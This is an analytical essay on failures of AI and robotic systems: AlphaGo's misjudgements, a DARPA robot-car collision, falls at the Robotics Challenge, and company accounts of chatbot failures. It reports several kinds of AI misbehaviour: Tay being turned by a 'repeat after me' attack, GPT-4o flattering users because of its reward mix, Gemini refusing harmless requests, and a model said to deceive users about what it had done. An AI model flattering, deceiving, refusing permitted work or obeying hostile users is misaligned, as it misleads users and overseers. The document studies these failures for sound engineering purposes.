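In the 2020 interview, Silver said the team already knew before the match that in about one game in five AlphaGo would develop what they called a delusion, a misunderstanding of the position that lasted for tens of moves. AlphaGo otherwise seemed to play far above any human, but a delusion could make it lose. Silver said he had therefore predicted a 4–1 win.

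The arithmetic modestly supports that prediction. If each game had an independent 20% chance of a delusion, and every delusion cost the game, the chance of exactly one loss in five was 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That makes 4–1 the most likely score, ahead of 5–0 at 33%. The prediction is also a recollection from four years later. Silver said that his colleagues' guesses had varied widely, and the company said after the match that winning four games had surprised everyone, including the company itself.

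If the one-in-five rate is right, the team had learned from its tests that AlphaGo had weaknesses and roughly how often they mattered, but not which positions exposed them. Any one of these positions might come up only once in many thousands of games, but together they came up in a fifth of games. Exposing the weaknesses did not require a champion, though Lee's skill probably made them more damaging.

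The safeguard that worked for "Toronto" also fails during a delusion, because the program's confidence stays high while it misjudges the position. Game 5 showed the team how hard it was to recognize a delusion from the outside. AlphaGo made an early move that looked like another blunder, and its estimate stayed favourable. Silver and his colleagues were convinced until the last few moves that it was deluded again, but it won the game.

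Silver's lesson was that designers should trust a system whose judgement exceeds their own. That is poor general advice, because anyone who had trusted the program's estimate in Game 4, two days earlier, would have been wrong from move 79 to move 87. The two games together suggest that neither the program's score nor its builders' impression was a reliable sign of a delusion while it was happening.

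### Silver's prediction about self-play

In a part of the interview also released as AI Podcast Clips' *AlphaZero and Self Play*, Silver traced AlphaGo's errors to the human games it started from, its search and its learning algorithm. He argued that the only way to remove errors from a complex system is to let it correct them itself. In self-play, a program may rate a position as winning and then lose from it. The loss shows that the estimate was too high, and training lowers it. More self-play should therefore correct more delusions.

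His evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned from self-play without human games and beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Okun describes an intermediate version trained on its predecessors' self-play games. DeepMind measured it as three stones stronger than the Seoul version, meaning that it could give that version about three extra stones at the start and still play an even game. Silver warned that such figures might not carry over to games against people.

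When the interviewer asked whether correcting one error might create others, Silver agreed that it does, but said the process still moves towards perfect play. He said theory guarantees this for a program that can store every position separately in a table. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, too many for any table, and Silver compared this with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. The guarantee does not cover AlphaGo or its successors because they rely on neural networks. A neural network has to use the same internal numbers for many positions, so correcting its evaluation of one can make its evaluation of another worse.

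Self-play has a second limit. It corrects an error only if the program reaches the position where the error occurs and then finds the move that exploits it. When both sides are copies of one program, both may overlook that move. The side that made the error then wins anyway, so training does not correct it.

Silver made his claim testable. He predicted that if someone ran AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, with more computing power than DeepMind had, the new version would beat the old one 100–0. If someone repeated this a few years later, the newest version would beat that one 100–0, and he expected the pattern to continue for at least his lifetime.

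This is a good test of whether self-play keeps making programs stronger, but a weak test of whether it removes delusions. Two versions trained the same way could share a blind spot that neither exploits, and the score would still be 100–0. A more direct test would use an adversary, a program trained solely to beat one particular system. If self-play removes delusions, adversaries should find it steadily harder to win as their target trains longer, and eventually even a newly trained adversary should fail. Researchers have since attacked later Go programs this way, while a 2026 match again set a human, the professional Shin Jin-seo, against a program, KataGo.

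## Collisions and falls at robot contests, reconstructed from recorded data

DeepMind's public explanation of AlphaGo's loss was brief, but Fletcher and colleagues, the engineers behind two driverless cars that collided in 2007, published a joint 33-page paper based on both cars' logs. With both logs, they could compare what each car's software had registered with what the other car was actually doing.

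MIT's Land Rover, Talos, and Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe, Skynet, collided at the DARPA Urban Challenge in Victorville, California, on 3 November 2007. Each entrant had to cover 60 miles in six hours without a driver while obeying California's traffic rules. A DARPA employee followed each robot in a chase car and could pause the robot by radio. Both cars finished, with only minor scrapes from the collision. Talos came fourth of the six finishers, according to Leonard, How and colleagues in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*.

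Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls among the eleven robots during the six-hour race:

| Time into the race | Robots | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and met two oncoming cars |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben began changing lanes into the spot where DARPA had paused Knight Rider |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path |
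| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | Collision in an open area |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Talos braked and swerved to avoid Odin |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Collision at an intersection |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Talos turned left across Ben's path |

Talos appears in five of the seven incidents, but that count doesn't show that it was the most dangerous car in the race, because the list may be incomplete. The researchers compiled it from the webcast and the logs of their own cars, which included Talos, so they could easily have missed a close call between two other robots away from the cameras.

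### Skynet's stops and starts

Both cars were trying to join the Main Circuit, an oval road, from its southern entrance. Skynet arrived first. Its software represented each lane as a polygon built around straight lines between the GPS points on DARPA's map. This worked well on straight roads and gentle curves, but on a sharp turn the polygon cut the corner and left out part of the real lane. Concrete barriers on the right took up much of the remaining space.

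Skynet's planner excluded any path outside the polygon. A small error in a barrier's estimated position could therefore leave it with no path, and Skynet would brake. The error usually cleared within one or two planning cycles of a tenth of a second each, and Skynet drove on. To spectators, the car seemed to stutter, and this happened several times at this corner during the race. The problem was worse because Skynet was close to the barriers, and its lasers and radars gave more false readings within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

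Skynet's software then made a longer error. While working out which sensor readings came from the same object, it assigned some wrongly and detected a phantom obstacle in the lane. Skynet braked hard. The phantom disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the planner had marked the lane as blocked and started a recovery routine, which backed the car up towards the stop line.

The routine became more permissive each time it failed. It first ignored small obstacles, and Skynet moved forward until the path again seemed blocked. It then dropped the lane boundaries, but the barriers still appeared to be in the way. A rule against reversing twice, meant to prevent an endless loop, left Skynet waiting on a timer. Just as Talos pulled out to pass on the left, a slight change in the sensor data made the path look clear, and Skynet started forward.

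Skynet's planner did not account for Talos, which was outside the lane polygon and did not block Skynet's intended path. Skynet's side lasers scanned vertically, so they gave only a rough position for a car alongside and did not measure its speed. Talos entered the view of the front lasers about a second before the impact.

### Talos's path around Skynet

Talos had been waiting behind Skynet's chase car on a road where two lanes had just merged into one. MIT's software mapped lanes as valleys in a plateau, then levelled the ridge between neighbouring lanes. At the merge, it correctly stopped drawing the left lane but kept levelling the ground beside the right one, which made the remaining lane 3 metres too wide on the left. Talos would have queued behind the chase car if the map had been correct, but it drove past as if the car were parked beside a wide road.

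Talos stopped while Skynet backed into the space Talos was heading for. After Skynet moved forward again, Talos drove to the stop line, checked for traffic from the left, found none and entered the intersection. Its software had detected Skynet but classified it as a cluster of static objects.

Talos did not register Skynet as moving because MIT's software treated an object as moving only if its measured speed exceeded 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h. Skynet was doing about 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. A lower threshold would have filled the map with false moving objects. As Talos drove along, its lasers picked up different parts of a wall or barrier, and this changing view could look like movement. A patch of wall seen through a narrow gap could produce the same readings as an approaching car.

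Talos's software closed off the road ahead of any object it counted as moving. It did not count Skynet as moving, so Talos planned a tight path around it, as it had done around concrete barriers all day. Talos then turned right, towards Skynet, to line up with its lane on the Main Circuit. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still.

The logs give the last moments in fractions of a second:

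| Time relative to impact | Skynet | Talos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s before | Begins tracking Talos as a moving obstacle | Is passing on Skynet's left |
| 0.55 s before | Continues forward | Finds its planned paths blocked and starts replanning |
| 0.5 s before | Loses track of Talos and assumes it will keep its speed and heading | Is still replanning |
| 0.4 s before | Continues forward | Is coasting when DARPA pauses it |
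| Impact | Has not changed speed or direction | Is moving at 1.5 m/s |
| 0.75 s after | Is slowing rapidly or has stopped | Comes to rest |

Talos was travelling at about 2 metres per second when its paths became blocked, so it had roughly a metre to react. Its emergency plan was to brake as hard as possible while keeping the steering from its last workable path, which turned right. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that in an emergency the planner should have relaxed the lane limits and prioritised avoiding a collision.

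### The seven factors

The paper names seven contributing factors:

- A bug in Talos's lane drawing let it pass the chase car.
- Talos could not track slow-moving objects.
- Skynet assigned sensor readings to the wrong objects, which created phantom obstacles.
- Talos did not anticipate that a stationary car in traffic might start to move.
- Skynet did not allow for the movement of a car beside it in the intersection.
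- The need to reach its target lane restricted Talos's movements too much.
- Skynet's model of the lane made the drivable corridor too narrow.

The teams called every problem except the lane-drawing bug a hard trade-off, but they were judging their own work, and "trade-off" is a more favorable term than "mistake". The term fits the sensing problems well. Both teams had to decide how much to trust noisy readings, and they made opposite errors. Cornell's method sometimes detected an obstacle that did not exist, and MIT's threshold hid the movement of a real car. The term is less convincing for Skynet's lane polygon, since a more accurate outline of one sharp turn might have had few drawbacks.

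The lane-drawing bug is hard to classify as either an ordinary fault or a failure to generalize. It could occur without other traffic, and Talos would presumably have drawn the same lane too wide on every approach, which suggests an ordinary fault. But the levelling method worked on most roads and failed where a lane ended just before an intersection. Fletcher and colleagues call this a gap in test coverage. Some ordinary faults, like some failures to generalize, stay hidden until a system meets a road layout that nobody tested.

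### An earlier fix and a qualifying test

Until June 2007, Talos's software tried to recognize vehicles by their size and position in the lane, instead of dividing the world into static and moving objects as it did later. This produced many false detections in cluttered streets. It also caused a mistake during a test drive, when sensor noise made the software briefly lose a car at an intersection and then register it as a new arrival, so Talos incorrectly went first. The loss of an object's history also played a part in the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

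MIT's engineers concluded that later stages of the software relied too heavily on the labels "vehicle" and "not a vehicle", so they removed them. This mostly worked well in the race, but the software no longer had a category for a stopped car that was about to move. Several other teams dealt with part of this problem by marking stopped objects that their robots had previously detected moving.

Restoring the labels might not have prevented the crash. Fletcher and colleagues later ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded data. The detector found Skynet and the chase car in only a fraction of the frames and mistook trees and background clutter for vehicles. Even a perfect detector would have reported only that a car was there and how it was moving. Skynet's position looked much like that of the parked cars in one of the qualifying tests, where driving past them was correct.

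Human drivers interpreted such situations differently from the robots. In the race's first close call, Skynet was paused in the wrong lane, and the driver of an oncoming chase car drove onto the kerb rather than pass directly in front of it, although the road was wide enough to get by without doing so. DARPA said in a debriefing after the contest that its drivers were unnerved at being unable to make eye contact with the robots and had watched their front wheels instead to judge where they would go.

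The qualifying rounds also contributed to the collision. In a test called Area A, the robots had to merge between concrete barriers while heavy traffic came towards them. They needed to get into the correct lane quickly, so both teams tuned their cars to do this. The Main Circuit was one-way where the collision happened, so a car that took longer to reach its lane would not have met oncoming traffic. The tuned behaviour still led both cars towards the same piece of road.

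This is a distribution shift in software that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand. The teams had fitted a behaviour to a test in which urgent driving was correct, and the software could not detect when the reason for urgency was absent. Fletcher and colleagues propose adding this kind of information to digital maps, including how close a lane is to oncoming traffic.

### What the cars' logs can establish

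Spectators saw Skynet stop and reverse in an empty intersection for no apparent reason. The logs show why, and in what order each program changed its estimates and plans. They also rule out the possibility that Talos's lasers missed Skynet, because Talos's software recorded Skynet's shape and planned a path around it. MIT put Talos's race logs online with software for viewing them, so outsiders could check much of this account.

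Some "what if" claims are also well supported. For example, the engineers could read the rules that determined whether Talos would have queued in a lane of normal width. It is harder to know what would have happened next, because Skynet's sensors would have received different readings if Talos had waited, and the recording does not contain them. A replay can test a new detector or predictor on old data, but it cannot show how two cars would have reacted to each other if one had behaved differently.

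The logs are even less useful for estimating how often the collision would happen again. They show how often some of the contributing factors occurred. For example, Skynet started its recovery routine ten times in six hours, and only one of those episodes led to this crash. But seven factors had to coincide, and they may not have been independent. If such collisions occur at a steady average rate, observing one in a single race gives a 95% confidence interval for that rate of about one in 40 races to more than five per race.

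The other incidents are better evidence than this calculation. Ninety minutes before it hit Skynet, Talos collided with Caroline, which was creeping forward while Talos's software registered it as stationary. Fifty minutes after hitting Skynet, Talos turned in front of Ben, which was moving slowly but which the software had also classified as a static obstacle. Talos therefore misjudged slow cars in three of the seven incidents, involving three different robots. The exact sequence of events at the Main Circuit may have been a fluke, but one of its main causes was a persistent weakness in Talos.

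### The falls of 2015

DARPA's later contest for rescue robots, the Robotics Challenge, produced many more failures, but there is less published evidence about each one. DARPA started the contest after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, where existing robots were of little use. The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Remote operators picked out targets in camera images and laser scans, while the robot's software usually handled balance and the details of movement. During the "indoor" tasks, DARPA interrupted the main data link for up to 30 seconds at a time.

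Twenty-three teams competed, and each had one official run a day. In a chapter of *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018), the contest's organizers counted 14 falls on the first day and 12 on the second, and equated the total with just over half of all official runs. Because one robot fell twice on the first day, the share of runs with a fall was lower. Only CHIMP, a Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) robot with tracks on its limbs, got up by itself. IEEE Spectrum describes people rushing in with a gantry to hoist up fallen robots. The book's editors compare the contest to DARPA's 2004 race for driverless cars, in which no entrant got further than 7.3 miles.

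In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues tried to explain the falls. They belonged to WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and CMU. They asked every team for a voluntary account of what had gone wrong and reviewed videos of the event, partly because of a dispute between the two teams with CMU members. CHIMP's operators had aimed for a fast time and their robot fell, while WPI-CMU had deliberately gone slowly and its two-legged robot stayed upright. Someone had claimed that CHIMP would not have fallen at WPI-CMU's pace.

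Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that any robot fell because it moved too fast, but hurrying did cause problems for the operators. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset, in which people physically repositioned the robot. After the contest, the researchers thought the main problem was the operators, not the robots as they had expected.

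The researchers do not give the percentages of falls caused by operators, software and hardware, and such a breakdown would be hard to defend. Their figure for operator error counts teams rather than falls, includes other mishaps, and depends on how each team described its own mistakes. WPI-CMU itself ranked seventh, just outside the six. In the 2018 version of the study, the researchers call their observations "anecdotal rather than firm statistical results".

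The examples show all three kinds of cause, sometimes in the same fall. The three leading teams that used Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, all had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance, even though they had tested extensively in simulation and on copies of the course. At IHMC, a Florida research institute whose team came second, one of these bugs helped cause a fall on the stairs. That fall had other causes too, which a table listing one cause per fall would omit.

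Hardware failed often. WPI-CMU's Atlas went only hours, or at most days, between breakdowns, and its forearms were especially unreliable. Communication also failed where DARPA had promised a full connection. WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, and CHIMP reportedly lost its connection during several tasks, including the driving task, in which it crashed the car. These are ordinary faults, although Atkeson and colleagues admit they could easily have programmed their robot to continue on its own after losing contact.

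### A fault that did not end in a fall

A breakdown did not always cause a fall. *No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, 2015) describes how the right forearm of WPI-CMU's robot failed on the second day as the robot began to cut the wall. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The team's fall-prediction software stopped the movement, and an operator recovered the robot.

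The software calculated a point on the ground:

CCP = c + v√(z/g) + Δ

Here c is the position of the robot's centre of mass above the ground, v is its horizontal velocity, z is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms give the "capture point", roughly where the robot would have to step to come to rest. The correction Δ accounts for outside forces and for errors in the robot's estimated centre of mass. A steady horizontal push F on a robot of mass m adds Fz/(mg).

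Suppose a 150-kilogram robot has its centre of mass one metre up and is moving backwards at 0.1 metres per second. This velocity shifts its capture point back by about 3 centimetres. If the drill is also pushing the robot back with a force of 75 newtons, the correction Δ adds about 5 centimetres. An ordinary capture point leaves out Δ, so it would miss more than half of the total shift. WPI-CMU's software froze the robot's arms and kept its balance control running when the corrected point left a safe area between and around the feet.

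The team's logs therefore contain near-falls as well as completed tasks. In the rehearsal, the same estimate of outside forces had stopped the robot when its head guard caught on a door frame. A count of falls would miss WPI-CMU's faults because it includes only faults that got past the safeguards.

### What the teams had not rehearsed

Some failures followed very small changes. KAIST, the South Korean team that won, had trouble because the drill bit at the contest was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. CHIMP struggled with variations in friction. According to Spenko and colleagues, several teams reported failures after late, minor changes to the tasks.

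In these failures, the robots could not generalize to conditions only slightly different from those in practice. The teams knew most of the tasks in advance and had built copies of them, so the contest mainly tested what Chollet calls local generalization. A copy of a course can have the right dimensions and still leave out the variation that matters. Practicing on it can even lead engineers to tune their software to one drill bit or one floor.

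The most important difference was the absence of a safety line. According to Robohub, teams did almost all their testing with a crane, hoist or tether to catch the robot, because a fall could seriously damage it. The 2015 Finals did not allow one. The official rehearsal, also held without safety lines, was the best chance for IHMC and WPI-CMU to test under contest conditions, but both teams skipped most of the tasks because they feared that a fall would wreck their robots before the contest.

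The fear was only partly justified. Boston Dynamics repaired the damage from IHMC's two falls overnight, and the robot finished the whole course the next day. MIT's robot broke a forearm in a fall on the first day, had to skip the drill task and did worse on the second day. IHMC also reported that its operators worked differently once a fall no longer ended a run, and that the robot walked faster and fell less often.

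WPI-CMU had not rehearsed the full staircase in its laboratory because the frame that held the safety line was too low for the robot to reach the top, and the team did not trust the robot to climb without a line. The robot first climbed the whole staircase at the Finals, where it succeeded on both days. It failed twice, both times at the drill task, which the team had rarely been able to practise because its forearms kept breaking.

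## Company explanations after chatbot, search and agent launches

Engineers at the robot contests published much of what they found in their recordings. When a commercial launch goes wrong, the fullest account is usually a post on the company's blog. Several of these posts are detailed enough to show how conditions after launch differed from those in testing.

### Users unlike the testers

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours the account was parroting racist and political remarks and then composing its own. Two days after the release, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". PCWorld reported that he said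 the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld mentions a common theory that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay then added their phrases to its vocabulary. Microsoft had good reason not to describe the method, since people could then have repeated it, but without a description nobody outside the company can test the explanation. If the theory is right, the command would have worked just as well for a Microsoft tester, so Tay failed partly because Microsoft missed a test of a simple feature. With thousands of strangers trying to make Tay misbehave, someone was likely to find the command. If Tay was learning from its conversations, these hostile users also made the damage worse by supplying its training data. Microsoft was equally vague about its remedy, which was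 to withdraw Tay and bring it back once the vulnerability was fixed.

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are short AI-written answers, in search results to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared one that took the question "How many rocks should I eat?" seriously and another that suggested glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In a post about the errors titled *AI Overviews*, Google explained that the feature searches for relevant pages and shows only information that top results support. Hardly anyone had asked about eating rocks before, and few serious pages discuss it, so the system summarized a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website.

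The system could have produced this answer even if every part worked as designed. The design relied on high-ranking pages being sincere, which is a safe assumption when many serious pages compete for a place. Before the launch, Google tested the feature with deliberate attacks, samples of typical queries and a portion of real search traffic. A sample of typical queries will almost never contain a question that almost nobody asks, but with billions of searches a day, strange questions are common as a group, like the positions that triggered AlphaGo's delusions.

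Google pointed readers to Google Trends, its public record of search interest, to confirm that the rock question was new. That makes a shortage of material a strong explanation for the rock answer, but it fits the glue answer less well. Keeping cheese on a pizza is an ordinary kitchen problem, so there must be plenty of sincere advice about it. The system seems to have picked a forum post over better pages because it failed to recognize that the post was a joke.

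The company made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and users' posts, and stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of queries where they had not helped. Most of the changes it listed restrict where an answer appears or which pages it can draw on. These changes are sensible, but they leave open whether the system got better at telling a joke from advice.

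Google also reported that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. The figure covers answers that were harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, but not false answers that broke no rule. It also counts each question once, no matter how many people typed it. Google wrote only that the accuracy of AI Overviews was "on par" with that of featured snippets, an older feature that highlights information from a web page, and gave no percentage for either.

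### Conversations longer than expected

Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot in February 2023. During long exchanges, the chatbot gave some users strange or rude replies, and in the most famous exchange it told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. After a week of testing, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that Bing could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suggested that this happened because very long sessions could "confuse the model on what questions it is answering" and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

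Microsoft did not describe a mechanism, but a plausible one is that each odd reply made further odd replies more likely. A chatbot of this kind bases each reply on the text so far. At the start, much of that text is the developer's instructions, but twenty questions later, most of it is the conversation itself, including any odd replies.

Microsoft's post contains good evidence of a distribution shift. The company had built a search tool, and it wrote that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot for social entertainment. A few sessions had lasted two hours. Microsoft did not disclose how long its own test conversations had been, which would settle whether there was a shift.

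Two days after that post, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. Its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If questions and replies both count as messages, those conversations ran to at least 25 turns, so the share that reached 15 questions was probably larger than 1%. Even 1% of a million conversations is 10,000, enough for users to keep posting screenshots of alarming replies.

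The five-turn limit dealt with the problem but did not test the explanation, because ending sessions early would have helped whether the cause was length, copied tone or both. Microsoft then raised the limit step by step, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* records when it again allowed the number of questions that had caused trouble. If Microsoft had published the rate of bad replies at each step, outsiders could have roughly tested the effect of length. The result would still have been hard to interpret, because Microsoft was also adjusting the chatbot daily and had let users choose a precise, balanced or creative tone. A researcher with access to the model could test the explanation by varying the length of a conversation and the user's tone separately.

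### Corrections and rewards that spread

In February 2023, Google's publicity for its chatbot Bard showed it crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. At the beginning of February 2024, Bard's successor, Gemini, gained the ability to make pictures of people. Users who asked for historical scenes received images that included Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Others found that Gemini refused harmless requests. Google paused the feature about three weeks after its launch.

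Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and treated innocuous requests as sensitive.

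Raghavan's first cause accounts well for the pictures. A request for a football player leaves the player's ethnicity open, so showing a variety is reasonable, but a request that names an ethnicity or a historical setting does not leave that choice open. Anyone with access to Gemini before the pause could have tested this explanation by submitting pairs of requests that differed only in whether they specified an ethnicity or setting. The test would have shown the pattern but not which part of the system produced it, because "tuning" could mean further training of the model or wording that the software added to each request. The second cause is too vague to test, because Raghavan wrote that the caution grew "over time" without naming or dating the change behind it.

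People commonly ask for historical pictures, whereas few ask for advice on eating rocks. A tester with a short list of periods and places would probably have found the problem in an afternoon, so the failure looks more like a gap in testing than an unforeseeable situation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apparently took a similar view. Michigan Public (2024) carried a report on his note to staff, in which he called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised improved launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming", meaning tests and deliberate attacks.

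Unlike Google, which applied its correction everywhere, OpenAI applied a reward in only one setting, but the behaviour still spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best-documented company explanation of 2026, although the fault was trivial. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The references multiplied again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Gizmodo reports complaints that goblins came up in "almost every conversation".

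OpenAI found that 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, so goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

The instructions partly explained why Nerdy talked about goblins, but not why ChatGPT did so without those instructions. OpenAI's researchers examined reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, the responses are scored, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. They compared responses to the same task with and without creature words, and found that the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI applied that score only with the Nerdy instructions, but during training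 the words also became more common without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also reused some of the model's responses as examples for later training, and suspects that this loop strengthened the habit. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

The model generalized a habit from one setting to others where nobody wanted it. A later observation supports this explanation. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so its training examples still contained the creatures.

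The post does not describe the decisive experiment, which would be to train the same model twice, with and without the reward. OpenAI had added an instruction to its programming tool Codex to keep GPT-5.5 from talking about goblins, and it published a command that removes the instruction, so outsiders can check a small part of the story.

### Good results on the wrong measure

In April 2025, an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and by Sunday had noticed a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

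In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much attention to "short-term feedback". A few days later, it gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

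Changes that look harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a quarter of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.725 against 0.6. A second change that adds another quarter would look just as harmless by itself. With both changes, ratings make up half of the total, the flattering reply scores 0.70 against 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

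Before the launch, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over these testers.

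A larger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. The participants were real ChatGPT users, so they did not differ from the public in the way Tay's testers did. Adding more of them would have produced the same misleading result with greater confidence. Bing had a milder version of this problem in its first week, when Microsoft could truthfully report that 71% of ratings for its AI answers were positive even though some users were getting rude replies in long chats.

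The designers' assumption that user approval indicates quality is a better candidate for a failure to generalize than the model, which did roughly what its training rewarded. Approval is a fair guide to quality when someone wants a recipe or a formula, but a worse one when someone wants support for a bad decision. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. If so, the company was relying on a measure that had become less suitable as the product's use changed.

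If OpenAI's explanation is right, a model trained with the same update but without the new reward would flatter users less. Only OpenAI can check this. Testing every combination of even the three changes it named would require training eight versions of the model, and OpenAI reported no such experiment. It called its findings an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part".

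OpenAI employees also gave differing accounts, collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at the company, wrote that the update had launched with a system message (the standing instructions a model receives) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour, wrote that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using feedback. Both could be right. A bad instruction would be closer to an ordinary fault, like the outdated instructions that xAI blamed for its chatbot Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. OpenAI said the new instructions on Sunday night reduced the flattery, but instructions can suppress flattery that came from training, so this doesn't show what caused it.

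OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when metrics looked good. Consistent with that promise, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes a delay rather than a cancellation.

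Anthropic has published an explanation that isolates one cause more convincingly. In early 2026, users complained for weeks that its programming tool Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| In effect | What Anthropic changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times | Users found the tool less intelligent |
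| 26 March to 10 April | Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug cleared it again at every turn, so the model lost track of its reasons |
| 16 to 20 April | Told the model to keep its text short | Coding quality fell |

Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like one vague decline. The second change contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in sessions left idle, and both human and automated code reviews missed it. Anthropic later ran the faulty code through its automated reviewer again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

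Anthropic released the third change with Opus 4.7 to make the new model less wordy. The change was an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and usually 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When complaints came in, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

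Anthropic's engineers changed one thing and measured the effect, which is the kind of evidence missing from OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. Anthropic also published the instruction, so outsiders can add it to their own prompts and run a programming test. The evidence is still weak because it comes from one unnamed test in a set of unstated size, and Anthropic gave no margin of error. Some tests in a large set will show small drops by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes chance less likely.

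More testing of the usual kind would have helped with only some of these launches. Hostile testers might have found Tay's weakness, and longer test conversations might have exposed Bing's. Google needed to test Gemini on image requests where showing a diverse range of people was wrong. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy in GPT-4o, or listen to the testers who had already noticed the problem.

### A helpful assistant as shopkeeper

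Anthropic suspected that eagerness to please also caused an AI shopkeeper's losses. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. This was an experiment rather than a product launch, and the public learned of its failures from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

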